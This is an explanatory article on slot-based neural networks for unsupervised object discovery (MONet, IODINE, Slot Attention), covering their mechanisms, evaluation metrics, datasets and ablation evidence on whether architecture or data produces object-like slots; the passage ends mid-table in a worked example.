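# Slot-based neural networks and whether structure imposes objecthood

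## What slot models are and what they could show about objects

Slot-based neural networks are computer-vision models that describe an image with a small set of separate vectors instead of one. Each vector, or slot, is a list of numbers that describes one part of the scene, and all slots share the same format. The best-known examples are MONet (2019), IODINE (2019) and Slot Attention (2020). When researchers train such a model on simple computer-generated pictures, such as coloured blocks on a grey floor, each slot usually comes to describe one block, even though the network is given no outlines or labels.

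This result bears on whether a system groups the world into objects because of how it is built or because of what it has seen, a question that philosophers and psychologists ask about people and animals. In *Visual Reference and Iconic Content*, Echeverri asks a related question about vision, which is whether the mechanisms that make humans and other animals see the world as divided into objects carry representational content or belong directly to the functional architecture of the visual system. Researchers can give a neural network a different architecture or train it on specially made images, but they cannot make comparable changes to an infant's visual system or visual experience.

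A slot model's structure might explain why it has separate units at all, and it might also explain which regions of the image become the units. These two claims need separate evidence. Given a photograph of a striped mug on a table, a network with five slots will return five vectors because its designer allotted five. One vector may cover the mug, each may cover a stripe, or the five may cut the picture into vertical bands; the number of slots alone does not determine which. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), who introduced IODINE in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, write that they built a "basic intuition about the existence of objects" into the model's structure. The existence of several units is therefore a design assumption, but the model might learn during training where their boundaries fall.

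### From one code to several slots

Most slot models are autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is called the latent code because it doesn't appear in the data. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, so it requires no labels. Because the code is much smaller than the image, the networks can rebuild the image accurately only by exploiting regularities in the pictures.

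A single code can work well for a scene with one object. Greff and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the code and keeps it close to a simple probability distribution. When they trained it on scenes with one object, individual numbers in the code corresponded to meaningful properties of the object. When they trained the same network on scenes with several objects, changing one number altered several properties of several objects. In IODINE, by contrast, changing one number in one slot altered one property of one object.

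A slot autoencoder replaces the single code with K vectors. In the version that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, describe, the decoder turns each slot on its own into a small picture and a mask, which is a map of how much of each pixel belongs to that slot. The rebuilt image is the weighted sum of the K pictures. For pixel i,

x̂ᵢ = Σₖ mᵢₖ μᵢₖ, with Σₖ mᵢₖ = 1,

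where μᵢₖ is the colour that slot k supplies and mᵢₖ is its share of the pixel. Since the shares sum to one, a slot can only gain a pixel at the expense of the others. This rule is the competition between slots.

Nothing in the formula refers to objects. Suppose a model with two slots is given an image of a red disc on the left and a blue disc on the right. Each slot could take one disc and some of the background around it, or one slot could take the top half of the image and the other the bottom half. With enough capacity, the model could reconstruct the image perfectly either way. The trained network settles on one division because of an inductive bias, a feature of the design or training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The question of where objecthood comes from in these models is therefore which inductive biases lead them to divide images into objects,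 and whether those biases would have the same effect on other images.

### Object files and the binding problem

Psychologists had described something like a slot decades earlier. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system creates a temporary record, or "object file", of each object it attends to and updates that record as the object moves or changes. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues write that their slots act "akin to *object files*" because all slots share one format and any slot can hold any object. They contrast slots with network units that each specialise in one kind of thing.

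The analogy between slots and object files is imperfect. *What Is an Object File?* (2021) argues that object files have a propositional format, with discrete symbols for separate features, whereas a slot is a vector of continuous numbers. (The same article defends a "multiple-slots view", but its slots are compartments for features inside one file.) There is also a dispute about object files similar to the one about networks. On a popular view, the object-file system has internalised three-dimensionality, cohesion and boundedness as principles that specify what counts as an object. *What Do Object Files Pick Out?* (2022) finds the evidence for this view compatible with a more permissive one, on which object files follow the ordinary cues of perceptual grouping, and cites further evidence for the permissive view. If the permissive view is right, even the human system could have files as part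 of its structure and take object boundaries from general cues in the image.

Engineers had their own reason to want slots. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that ordinary networks cannot flexibly combine the pieces of information that belong to one thing, which they call the binding problem. For example, a network with one unit each for red, green, apple and pear would activate all four units when shown a red apple and a green pear. It would activate the same four for a green apple and a red pear, so the activations don't show which colour belongs to which fruit. Separate slots solve this because one vector can hold "red" and "apple" while another holds "green" and "pear".

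If identical slots all start out the same and receive the same input, they will all end up with the same content, so something has to make them differ. Slot Attention starts each slot from a different random value, while MONet fills its slots one after another. Both methods help keep the slots distinct without specifying what a slot should contain.

The 2020 survey gives no formula for choosing what a slot should contain. There is no generally agreed definition of an object, and the useful grouping depends on the task. It helps to treat a stack of chairs as one thing when carrying it into another room, but not when counting the chairs. A scene therefore often has several good decompositions, at different levels of detail. This matters for the evidence that follows, because every experiment scores its models against one decomposition that a person chose in advance.

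### What unlabelled images leave open

A network's code for a scene is disentangled if each number in it tracks one underlying factor, such as size or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning such a code without labels is impossible unless there are inductive biases in both the method and the data.

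The theorem applies to two or more hidden factors z₁, …, z_d that are statistically independent. Infinitely many reversible transformations f exist such that f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. For example, let an object's size s and brightness b be independent draws from a standard bell curve, and define u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. Then u and v are also independent draws from a standard bell curve. Any program that renders images from s and b can be rewritten to render the same images, with the same frequencies, from u and v. Images alone therefore give a network no basis for representing size and brightness rather than their mixtures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that an infinite supply of images would not help.

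Success depends on both the model's structure and the data it learns from. A bias built into the model narrows the solutions that training can reach, but those solutions are right only for images that arose in a way that matches them.

The theorem leaves open whether networks can find objects. Its proof covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and the paper points out that real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. The theorem also concerns single factors, and replacing size and brightness with u and v inside one slot does not change the division into slots.

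In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues worked out conditions under which the division into objects can be recovered. They assume that a renderer produces each image from several true slots, one per object. The renderer must be compositional, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one slot. It must also be irreducible, meaning that however an object's pixels are split into two sets, the sets share information. Formally, the matrix that describes how the slot's numbers affect all the object's pixels has a rank smaller than the sum of the ranks for the two sets. A slot would fail this test if the first half of its numbers controlled a cup and the second half controlled an unrelated spoon.

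Under these assumptions, a network that loses no information about the image and whose decoder is also compositional recovers each object in its own slot, up to the order of the slots and a reversible recoding within each. The argument depends on limited capacity. Parts of one object share information, so encoding them together saves space, whereas pieces of different objects share none, and a slot that mixed them would use up room that the rest of the scene needs. For the same reason, the theorem requires the network's code to have exactly as many numbers as the true description, a condition that working slot models routinely break.

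Here objecthood comes from both the network and the images. The network has a compositional decoder and a compact code, and the images contain regions whose parts share information only with one another. Real scenes meet these conditions only roughly. Brady and colleagues cite as exceptions reflections and translucent surfaces, where two objects affect one pixel, and the borders where one object hides another.

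### Three comparisons that could separate structure from data

To find out which side does what in an actual model, one can hold part of the experiment still and vary the rest.

One test is to keep the images the same and change the architecture. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues do this with a baseline called Slot MLP, which keeps the slots but replaces the competitive grouping step with a plain network that maps image features directly to them. If the slots no longer represent objects, the grouping step was contributing something on those images. But it may have contributed only a pressure to divide the picture, with the colours and edges of the training images determining where. If quite different architectures divide the images into the same regions, the explanation is probably something they share, above all the images.

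Changing the images while keeping the architecture fixed tests the boundaries more directly. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, defined seven measures of image complexity, four for objects (such as how much the colour varies within an object, or how irregular its outline is) and three for backgrounds. They altered datasets along these measures and trained more than 200 models. An architecture with a built-in notion of object should keep finding objects when the mugs become patterned and the table cluttered. If it starts to return patches of uniform colour instead, its built-in bias was towards something that coincided with objects in the earlier pictures. Success on simple renderings and failure on photographs would fit this second explanation.

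The remaining comparison removes learned parts from the grouping step. Slot Attention closely resembles soft k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each data point partly to each of k centres, with more weight on nearer ones, and then moves each centre to the weighted average of its points. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues name two key differences: Slot Attention learns how to compare image features with slots and how to update the slots. Without those learned parts, it is close to ordinary clustering. If this simpler version groups an image just as well, the grouping step contained no learned information about objects, and that information must already have been in the features it received. If performance collapses, training had added something to the step that clustering lacks, and that addition would still need to be identified.

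In all three comparisons, labels can enter unnoticed. Greff and colleagues trained IODINE without labels, but they picked the best settings for each model in their results table by its score against the annotated objects. Such choices can matter a lot. In the 2018 study of disentanglement, which covered more than 12,000 models trained on seven datasets, random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the good models apparently could not be identified without labels. So when a paper describes a slot model as unsupervised, it means the model was trained without labels, but someone may still have used labels to choose which trained model to report.

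### How researchers score a grouping

The usual score is the Adjusted Rand Index, or ARI. It compares two groupings of the same pixels, here the model's masks and the annotated objects, by going through all pairs of pixels. A pair counts as an agreement if both groupings put the two pixels together or both keep them apart. The share of agreements is the Rand index, RI, and the adjustment corrects it for chance:

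ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI).

On the adjusted Rand index (ARI), a perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. The order of the slots doesn't affect the score. FG-ARI, the foreground version, counts only the pixels of annotated objects. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes the highest overlap between each annotated object and any predicted mask, then averages these values over the objects. Overlap is the area the object and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover together.

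The scores can disagree sharply. Imagine an image of four by four pixels. Object A fills a block of four pixels on the left, object B a block of four on the right, and the other eight pixels, in the top and bottom rows, are background. Here are three possible groupings:

| Grouping | FG-ARI | mBO | ARI over all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of the image in one slot, right half in another | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
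| Background in one slot, A and B together in another | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Background in one slot, B in another, A split evenly between two more | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Cutting the picture down the middle gives a perfect FG-ARI. The eight object pixels form 28 pairs, and the cut handles every pair correctly, keeping each object's pixels together and separating A from B. Each slot also contains half the background, but this doesn't affect FG-ARI. mBO is lower, at 0.50, because each object fills only four of the eight pixels in its mask. But mBO is also 0.50 for under-segmentation, where both objects are in one slot and FG-ARI is zero. The last row shows over-segmentation, where one object is spread over two slots.

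Real benchmarks have the same weakness. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), which presents an alternative to slots, includes a trivial baseline that gives every pixel of a photograph the same label. On the Pascal VOC photographs, this baseline reaches an ARI without background (FG-ARI) of 0.499, when the best reported result was 0.296, though its mBO is low. It probably scores well because many of these photographs contain only one annotated object, so a single label groups the foreground perfectly. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) compares more recent methods, and the highest FG-ARI it lists for Pascal VOC is 0.256, about half the baseline's score, although details of the evaluation may differ. The paper describes FG-ARI as potentially unreliable.

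Researchers have tried several repairs. *The Background Also Matters* (2023) counts the background as one more group, as in the last column of the table. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a region's size, so a large background can dominate the result. *ClevrTex* (2021) therefore prefers mean intersection-over-union, which weights every object equally. The choice of annotation also matters. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) describes two versions of mBO, one for individual objects and one for classes. In a picture of two dogs, a slot that covers both is wrong under the first version and right under the second.

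### The datasets, and who decided what an object is

Each score needs a list of correct objects, and in each dataset someone drew it up.

- Multi-dSprites consists of flat coloured shapes that may overlap. Each shape the program pastes in is an object.
- CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, taken from the larger CLEVR collection. The solids are the objects; their shadows belong to the background.
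- Tetrominoes shows pieces like those in the game Tetris. Its makers count a whole piece as the object, and not the squares that compose it.
- Objects Room shows the inside of a coloured room with one to three objects in view. Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, who made it, provided seven masks per image: the floor, the sky, two adjoining stretches of wall and three objects.
- ClevrTex is a counterpart to CLEVR with rich textures on objects and backgrounds. Again the renderer's list of solids decides.
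- MOVi is a family of short simulated videos of rigid bodies, many of them falling and colliding. An object is whatever the simulator treats as one body.
- Pascal VOC is a set of photographs in which people outlined the members of 20 chosen categories, among them person, dog, car and chair.
- COCO, a larger set of photographs of everyday scenes, has human outlines for 80 categories.

In the synthetic datasets, an object is whatever the programmer handled as a unit, usually with its own colour or material. In the photographs, it is whatever fell under a category on the organisers' lists. Trees are on neither list, so a slot that picked out a tree exactly would get no credit for it. A smaller case of this occurs in CLEVR, where IODINE's slots tend to include an object's shadow, which moves with the object and is arguably sensible to store with it. Those pixels are annotated as floor, and FG-ARI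 leaves out the floor, so including the shadow does not affect the score.

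## MONet and IODINE: splitting a scene by reconstructing it

MONet and IODINE, two models from overlapping teams at DeepMind, both divide an image into parts by learning to reconstruct it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from compact codes, not finding objects, so if the slots come to represent objects, that division probably made the images easier to reconstruct.

### Why reconstruction might favour objects

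Burgess and colleagues designed MONet around the hypothesis that when scenes consist of similar pieces, processing them piece by piece is more efficient than processing them whole. A neural network has limited capacity, which depends on the number of its adjustable weights and the size of its code. A small network can handle one piece at a time and use the same weights for all of them, while a network that takes in the whole scene at once must handle every combination of pieces. Suppose a scene holds three objects and each can look 100 different ways. A network that processes them one at a time has to handle 100 appearances, but one that processes them together has to handle a million scenes. This example illustrates the advantage but overstates it, because real networks don't memorise scenes one by one.

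The hypothesis favours any division into pieces that recur from scene to scene, and whether those pieces are objects depends on the scenes.

In *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015) had already used a similar idea to define an object as a group of pixels that help to predict one another and carry no information about pixels outside the group. If a corner of a square is missing, the rest of the square helps to fill it in, but a nearby triangle doesn't. They trained an autoencoder to repair damaged images, then alternated between using it to rebuild the image separately from each group of pixels and shifting each pixel's assignment towards the group that had rebuilt it best. On four of six sets of simple black-and-white images, the groupings scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they had trained the autoencoder on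 images with one object each, so it had already learned what a single object looked like. Training on images with several objects also worked, but the scores were lower, and the method had to assign every pixel wholly to one group.

Brady and colleagues object that statistical definitions like this one misdescribe real objects. A coffee cup in a picture makes a table more likely, yet the two are separate objects. A network that saved capacity by exploiting every regularity might store them together. The programs that generate Multi-dSprites and CLEVR images place objects more or less at random, which removes most such correlations. The pieces that take the least capacity to store are therefore more likely to match the annotated objects in those images than in pictures of a kitchen.

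### How MONet divides an image

MONet fills its slots one after another. Its first component, the attention network, receives the image together with a map of how much of each pixel the model still has to account for. Burgess and colleagues call this map the scope. It starts at 1 for every pixel. At step k the attention network outputs a number αₖ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines the slot's mask mₖ and the new scope sₖ:

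mₖ = sₖ₋₁ × αₖ

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ × (1 − αₖ)

The last slot takes whatever scope is left, so the masks always sum to one.

In a model with three slots, if the attention for a pixel is 0.9 at the first step, the first slot receives 0.9 of the pixel and the scope falls to 0.1. If the attention is 0.5 at the second step, the second slot receives half of the remainder, 0.05, and the third slot receives the last 0.05. An early slot can therefore leave very little for later ones. Greff and colleagues, who compared MONet with their own model, IODINE, observed that MONet typically starts with the background, moves on to large objects at the front and ends with small or distant ones.

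The second component is a variational autoencoder, which receives the image and one mask. Its encoder describes the masked region with 16 numbers. Its decoder turns these numbers into a full-sized picture and its own version of the mask. The same autoencoder runs once for each slot with the same weights, which is how the design applies the efficiency hypothesis.

Training adjusts both components together to reduce a loss with three terms:

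L = −Σᵢ log Σₖ mᵢₖ p(xᵢ | zₖ) + β · KL(codes ‖ prior) + γ · KL(masks ‖ decoded masks)

Here xᵢ is the true colour of pixel i, zₖ is the code in slot k, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term is the reconstruction error, with each slot's error weighted by its mask. The second term keeps the codes close to a simple bell curve, which limits how much information they carry. The third term penalises a mask if the decoder can't rebuild it from the slot's code, which discourages outlines that are hard to describe. The constants β and γ weight the last two terms.

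Because of the weighting in the first term, a slot incurs no reconstruction penalty for what it draws outside its mask. On CLEVR, slots for partly hidden objects drew the hidden parts too, although the image showed something else there. Burgess and colleagues explain that the completed shape is simpler to describe than the visible fragment.

### Which term of the loss separates the slots

Komatsu, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Ablation Study to Clarify the Mechanism of Object Segmentation*, removed or replaced parts of MONet's loss and trained the model 100 times in each condition, from different random starting values. The table gives the median ARI, which excludes the background for Objects Room.

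| Training loss | Multi-dSprites | Objects Room |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without the term for the codes | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Without the term for the masks | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Reconstruction and mask terms only, with error measured on the blended image | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Removing the term that limits the codes made no significant difference. The mask term mattered on Objects Room but hardly at all on Multi-dSprites. The largest change came when Komatsu and colleagues kept the masks and slots but measured the reconstruction error on the finished picture instead of slot by slot (last row).

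For example, suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.5 and two slots each hold half of it, one predicting 0 and the other 1. The blend is 0.5, so the finished picture has zero squared error at that pixel, and training on that error would change neither slot. If the squared error is instead measured for each slot separately, it is 0.25 for both, and so is the weighted average. That error disappears only if every slot holding a share of the pixel predicts it correctly. For any given set of slot predictions, the mask-weighted loss is lowest when each pixel belongs entirely to the slot that predicts it best. Komatsu and colleagues call this a winner-take-all mechanism.

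To test the explanation, they wrote a simpler loss that kept little besides this mechanism. It scored 0.68 on Multi-dSprites and 0.76 on Objects Room, about as good as the original or better. When they instead measured the error on the finished picture in the same experiment, the scores were 0.34 and 0.39. These are much lower than the weighted version's scores but well above the near-zero scores in the table, so the collapse there probably also depended on how the terms were balanced.

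From this, Komatsu and colleagues conclude that each mask settles on the region that one code can represent best, and they equate this region with a single object. This is mostly true of their images, because a region that 16 numbers describe well is usually a simple shape in one colour. But the mechanism only explains why slots stop sharing pixels, and it would produce sharp masks even if a striped mug were split across several slots.

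### What happens when researchers supply the masks

Burgess and colleagues tested the efficiency hypothesis directly, in an experiment that leaves out the attention network. They trained only the component autoencoder on Objects Room and gave it seven ready-made masks for every image, under one of these conditions:

- **Whole image:** one mask covers everything and the other six are empty.
- **Correct elements:** the masks are the annotated ones for that image.
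- **Elements from another scene:** the masks are annotated ones too, but they belong to a different, randomly chosen image.

Reconstruction error was clearly lower with the correct masks than with the whole image in one mask. The whole-image model drew blurred objects and sometimes left one out. Masks from another scene gave the highest error, and the reconstructions had visible edges where those masks cut across the contents of the room.

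The model with correct masks had seven codes, while the whole-image model had to fit the scene into one, but this extra capacity probably didn't cause its advantage. The model with mismatched masks also had seven codes, and it did worse than the whole-image model. The second term of the loss, which reflects how much information the codes carry, also suggests that capacity wasn't the reason. It was about equal for the whole image and the correct masks, and higher for the mismatched masks.

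This is the clearest evidence in the MONet paper that the benefit of dividing an image depends on structure in the data. All conditions used the same autoencoder, and the correct and mismatched masks had the same typical shapes and sizes because they came from the same collection. The masks differed only in whether they matched the image, yet splitting the scene helped with the correct masks and hurt with the mismatched ones. If splitting were useful in itself, the mismatched masks should have helped too.

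The experiment can't show that the structure is objecthood. Each object in Objects Room has a single saturated colour, as do the walls and the floor, so a mask that fits an object also fits a patch of colour. If the objects were patterned, masks that followed objects would differ from masks that followed colour. The comparison also covers only three ways of dividing a room, so it shows that the annotated division is better than two alternatives, but not whether some other division would be better still.

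### Where the trained model departs from the annotation

When Burgess and colleagues trained the full model on Objects Room with seven slots, it did divide the scenes differently. It produced separate masks for the floor and for each object, and each object's mask included part of its shadow. But it put the wall and the sky into one mask, although the annotation treats the sky and two stretches of wall as three separate regions.

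A plausible reason is that drawing the sky and wall with one slot takes less information. The wall's colour changes from image to image, but the sky is always blue and always begins where the wall ends. A slot that already describes the wall and the camera angle therefore needs almost no further information to draw the sky. The floor has its own random colour, which takes extra information to describe, and it gets its own slot. If this is right, MONet groups parts of a scene that can be described together with little information, and the result matches the human annotation only where the annotators grouped the same parts. Komatsu and colleagues left the background out of their scores because they saw no single correct way to divide it.

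In newer slot models, too, a slot doesn't have to match one object. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) says that competition among slots encourages groups that line up with objects, but that a slot can still cover several objects, part of one, or background.

MONet nevertheless does more than group pixels by colour. Burgess and colleagues gave the trained model two extra slots and showed it rooms unlike those in training. It separated six objects, although no training image had more than three. It also separated four overlapping objects of the same colour on a floor of similar colour. These are selected examples without a score, but grouping by colour alone would have failed on the same-coloured objects. The model must have learned something about outlines or shading from its training images.

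### How IODINE refines its slots

IODINE has no attention network, and its masks come from the slots themselves. A single decoder, shared by all slots, turns each slot's vector zₖ into a predicted colour μᵢₖ and a raw mask score for every pixel i. A softmax, a function that converts any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one, then turns the scores of all slots at that pixel into masks mᵢₖ. The probability of the whole image x is

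p(x | z) = Πᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ N(xᵢ; μᵢₖ, σ²).

N is a bell curve centred on the slot's predicted colour, and σ sets its width. The formula describes a mixture model, which generates each pixel by picking a slot with a probability equal to its mask share, then drawing a colour from that slot's bell curve. Training raises the probability of the real images and, as in MONet, penalises codes that carry a lot of information.

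These equations express most of the assumptions about objects that Greff and colleagues built into IODINE. Several vectors represent the scene, and they share a format but vary independently in content. Greff and colleagues note that this independence doesn't hold in many real scenes, where cars, for example, are usually on streets. None of the assumptions specifies an object's outline, colour or size.

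In IODINE, a slot's code has to describe both the appearance of a region and its outline, so the slot can only take shapes that the code can express. MONet's attention network works from the full image and has no such bottleneck. Greff and colleagues suggest this could help MONet with complicated outlines.

An ordinary autoencoder would compute the slots from the image in one pass. Greff and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't suit a mixture of slots. The encoder would have to work out what each slot depicts and which pixels it covers, and each of these depends on the other. Any slot can account for any pixel, but once one does, the others don't need to, so the right content for each slot depends on the others. The order of the slots is also arbitrary, so seven slots with different contents can describe the same scene in 5,040 equally good arrangements, and the encoder has no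 basis for choosing among them in a single pass.

IODINE therefore starts with a rough guess and improves it in rounds:

1. The model draws a random vector for each slot from that slot's current probability distribution.
2. The decoder turns the vectors into pictures and masks, and the model computes how well they explain the image.
3. For each slot, a refinement network receives the image, the slot's picture and mask, and information about the remaining errors. This includes how well the other slots explain each pixel without this one.
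4. The network outputs a correction, which the model adds to the slot's distribution before the next round.

Training on CLEVR6 used five rounds. Masks and reconstructions changed little after the first three to five rounds. In one published example, two slots began with the same large cylinder and ended with different objects. The random draws let identical slots diverge, and each slot then receives error information showing which pixels the others have left unexplained.

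Refinement may matter more during training than afterward. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) presents a successor that extracts slots through a stack of layers and then refines them. Switching off the refinement stage after training only slightly reduces how well the model separates objects.

### Similar results from different procedures

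Greff and colleagues compared IODINE with MONet using FG-ARI. The scores are means over five training runs.

| Dataset | IODINE | MONet |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Multi-dSprites | 0.767 | 0.904 |

On CLEVR6, MONet and IODINE both find almost the same groups as the annotation. MONet works through the scene slot by slot and never revises a mask, while IODINE revises all slots together. Their agreement suggests that neither procedure is responsible for picking out the solids. But both models use the mask-weighted likelihood, a small code for each slot, the same type of decoder and the same images, and the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible.

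IODINE did clearly worse on Multi-dSprites, even though the dataset looks simpler to a human. Greff and colleagues attribute this mostly to blurred boundaries around the shapes and say they don't know what causes the blurring. MONet's score of 0.904 is uncertain, since Komatsu and colleagues obtained a median of 0.70 with the original loss. They used a different version of the dataset and usually stopped training earlier, while Greff and colleagues reported results from the settings that gave each model the best ARI. The difference between the two teams' MONet scores is larger than the difference between MONet and IODINE.

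Greff and colleagues removed inputs to IODINE's refinement network one at a time to see which ones it depends on. Removing an input usually had no noticeable effect. However, including the gradient, which measures how a change in a slot's code would alter the loss, often improved training substantially. The network also needed the image itself on Tetrominoes, but not on CLEVR6, where the information about errors was apparently enough.

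Changing the decoder had a much larger effect. IODINE normally uses a broadcast decoder, which copies the slot's vector to every pixel position, adds the position's coordinates and processes the result with small filters. Greff and colleagues replaced it with a more conventional decoder that builds the picture up from a coarse grid, and the score on CLEVR6 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The model still separated objects from the background, but it often put several objects into one slot or spread one object over several. The replacement hadn't been tuned much, so part of the drop might be avoidable. Even so, the model still had seven slots competing for every pixel, and that competition did not by itself give each object its own slot.

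A good mask doesn't guarantee that a slot contains information about only one object. Brady and colleagues trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes. Models came closer to one object per slot when they rebuilt the images accurately and few pixels depended on more than one slot. But the slots also held some information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. Each slot had 16 numbers to describe an object with only five properties, which left capacity for this extra information.

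### Ambiguous images

Greff and colleagues also tested IODINE on an arrangement of Tetris-like blocks that could be divided into valid pieces in three ways. Running the same trained model on this image repeatedly gave different results. Sometimes only the order of the slots changed, sometimes the model divided the blocks into different pieces, and occasionally it produced an invalid division. The variation comes from the random draws in each round of refinement. MONet computes its masks without randomness, so it would always divide the image the same way.

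The three divisions are valid only because every piece in the dataset consists of four square blocks in one of 17 arrangements. Nothing in IODINE's architecture specifies these shapes, so the model must have learned them from the training images. A model with the same structure trained on pieces of two or five blocks should divide the same picture differently. Greff and colleagues didn't run that test, but slots and competition alone could not have produced the result they did get. The training images explain why the model's randomness moves it between these particular answers.

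### When colour decides the grouping

The successes so far come from images in which each object has a fairly uniform surface. Greff and colleagues also trained IODINE on Textured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits combined with textures. The model learned to represent the background but mostly not the digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it mainly divided the images into regions of similar colour. It still found the solids in a grey version of CLEVR, which shows that differences in hue aren't necessary. But the grey solids still have smooth surfaces, and differences in brightness can partly replace differences in colour.

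In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020) compared three models with a baseline that used k-means clustering to group pixels by colour alone. The models were MONet, applied frame by frame; ViMON, a video version of MONet; and OP3, which extends IODINE to video. On videos of plain coloured shapes, the baseline detected 98% of the objects for at least four fifths of the time they were present, while OP3 detected 97% and MONet 74%. The baseline also produced almost one false detection for every real object, compared with about one for every sixteen real objects for OP3. Colour is therefore enough to find nearly every object in these videos, and the better models improve on the baseline mainly by producing fewer false detections.

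When all the shapes in a video had the same colour, every model became less accurate, OP3 especially. Models often merged objects of similar colour into one slot. This is a problem for the efficiency hypothesis, because two simple outlines in two slots should be easier to describe than one complicated outline in a single slot, whatever their colours. Weis and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the models handle overlap. The masks cover only the visible part of an object, so a partly hidden shape has a complicated outline even in its own slot, and splitting the objects then saves less.

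They then kept the simple shapes and their movements but filled the shapes and the background with pieces of ImageNet photographs. MONet's share of missed objects rose from 14% to 73%, and OP3's rose from 2% to 77%. People find the shapes easily in these videos because the shapes move differently from the background, but the models tended to split the picture along changes in colour. Yang and Yang later found similar weaknesses in both MONet and IODINE on datasets made from real images.

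Greff and colleagues blame the training data for the result on photographs, arguing that ImageNet probably lacks the variety of poses, lighting, sizes and positions that a model would need to learn objects from scratch. The loss could also explain the result. It measures colour errors pixel by pixel, and a short code can reproduce an evenly coloured region much more accurately than a patterned one. A model that minimises this loss might therefore keep grouping by colour even if it were trained on more varied photographs. Both explanations could be true, and these experiments don't distinguish between them.

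Weis and colleagues recommend changing the loss so that models reconstruct more abstract features of the image instead of its exact colours. Recent slot models do this. Slot-JEPA, for example, reconstructs a pretrained network's features for each image patch. Its slots still divide the scene by what they can jointly reconstruct, but the pretrained network largely determines which patches have similar features.

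## Slot Attention: how competition between slots groups an image

Slot Attention, introduced by Locatello and colleagues, refines its slots in rounds, as IODINE does, but decodes the image only once, after the last round. In each round it compares the slots with an encoder's description of the image and divides that description among them. On CLEVR6 this cut the training time on eight graphics processors from about seven days to about 24 hours. The grouping also happens in one small module, so researchers can remove parts of that module without changing the encoder, the decoder or the images.

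### The algorithm step by step

The module works on features rather than pixels. For a CLEVR picture, an encoder made of small filters produces 16,384 vectors, one for each position. Each vector contains 64 numbers that describe the pixel at that position and its surroundings. The module ignores the order of the vectors, so the encoder also adds to each one a code for its position's distance from the four edges of the picture.

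1. The module draws K starting slots at random from a bell curve. Training adjusts the centre and width of the curve, but all slots share it, and it is the same for every image.

2. It scores every slot against every position. Three learned matrices, called key, query and value, bring features and slots into a common space with D dimensions. The score of slot k at position i is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions:

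   Mᵢₖ = key(xᵢ) · query(sₖ) / √D

3. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares:

   aᵢₖ = exp(Mᵢₖ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

   At each position, the shares of all slots sum to one. This is the competition between slots.

4. For each slot, the module computes the weighted mean of the features, using the slot's shares as weights:

   uₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖ value(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢₖ

5. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, combines the old slot with uₖ. This small learned network sets, for each number in the slot, how much of the old value to keep. Another small network then adjusts the result. Both use the same weights for every slot.

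6. The module returns to step 2 with the updated slots. Locatello and colleagues train with three rounds.

The module also normalises the features and the slots (LayerNorm), which keeps their values in a similar range from round to round. After the first round, a slot often covers parts of several objects, but by the second, the slots specialise in single objects.

The decoder is the same type as IODINE's and uses a second softmax for its masks, so slots compete twice, for features in the grouping module and for pixels in the decoder. Training reduces the squared difference between the blended picture and the original. The scores for finding objects use the decoder's masks, not the shares in step 3.

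### One round worked by hand

The learned parts make it hard to see what the competition does by itself. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, strip them out. They compare slots and features directly, and the weighted mean becomes the new slot:

aᵢₖ = exp(β sₖ · xᵢ) / Σₗ exp(β sₗ · xᵢ), then sₖ ← Σᵢ aᵢₖ xᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢₖ

The constant β controls how sharply the slots compete. When β is large, a slot with a slightly higher score than the others gets nearly the whole patch.

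In this example, an image of a mug and a book, each partly red and partly blue, is cut into four patches. Two numbers describe each patch, one for how much it belongs to the mug and one for how much it belongs to the book. Slot 1 starts at (0.6, 0.4), slot 2 starts at (0.4, 0.6), and β is 5.

| Patch | Features | Dot product with slot 1 | Dot product with slot 2 | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 |
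|---|---|---|---|---|---|
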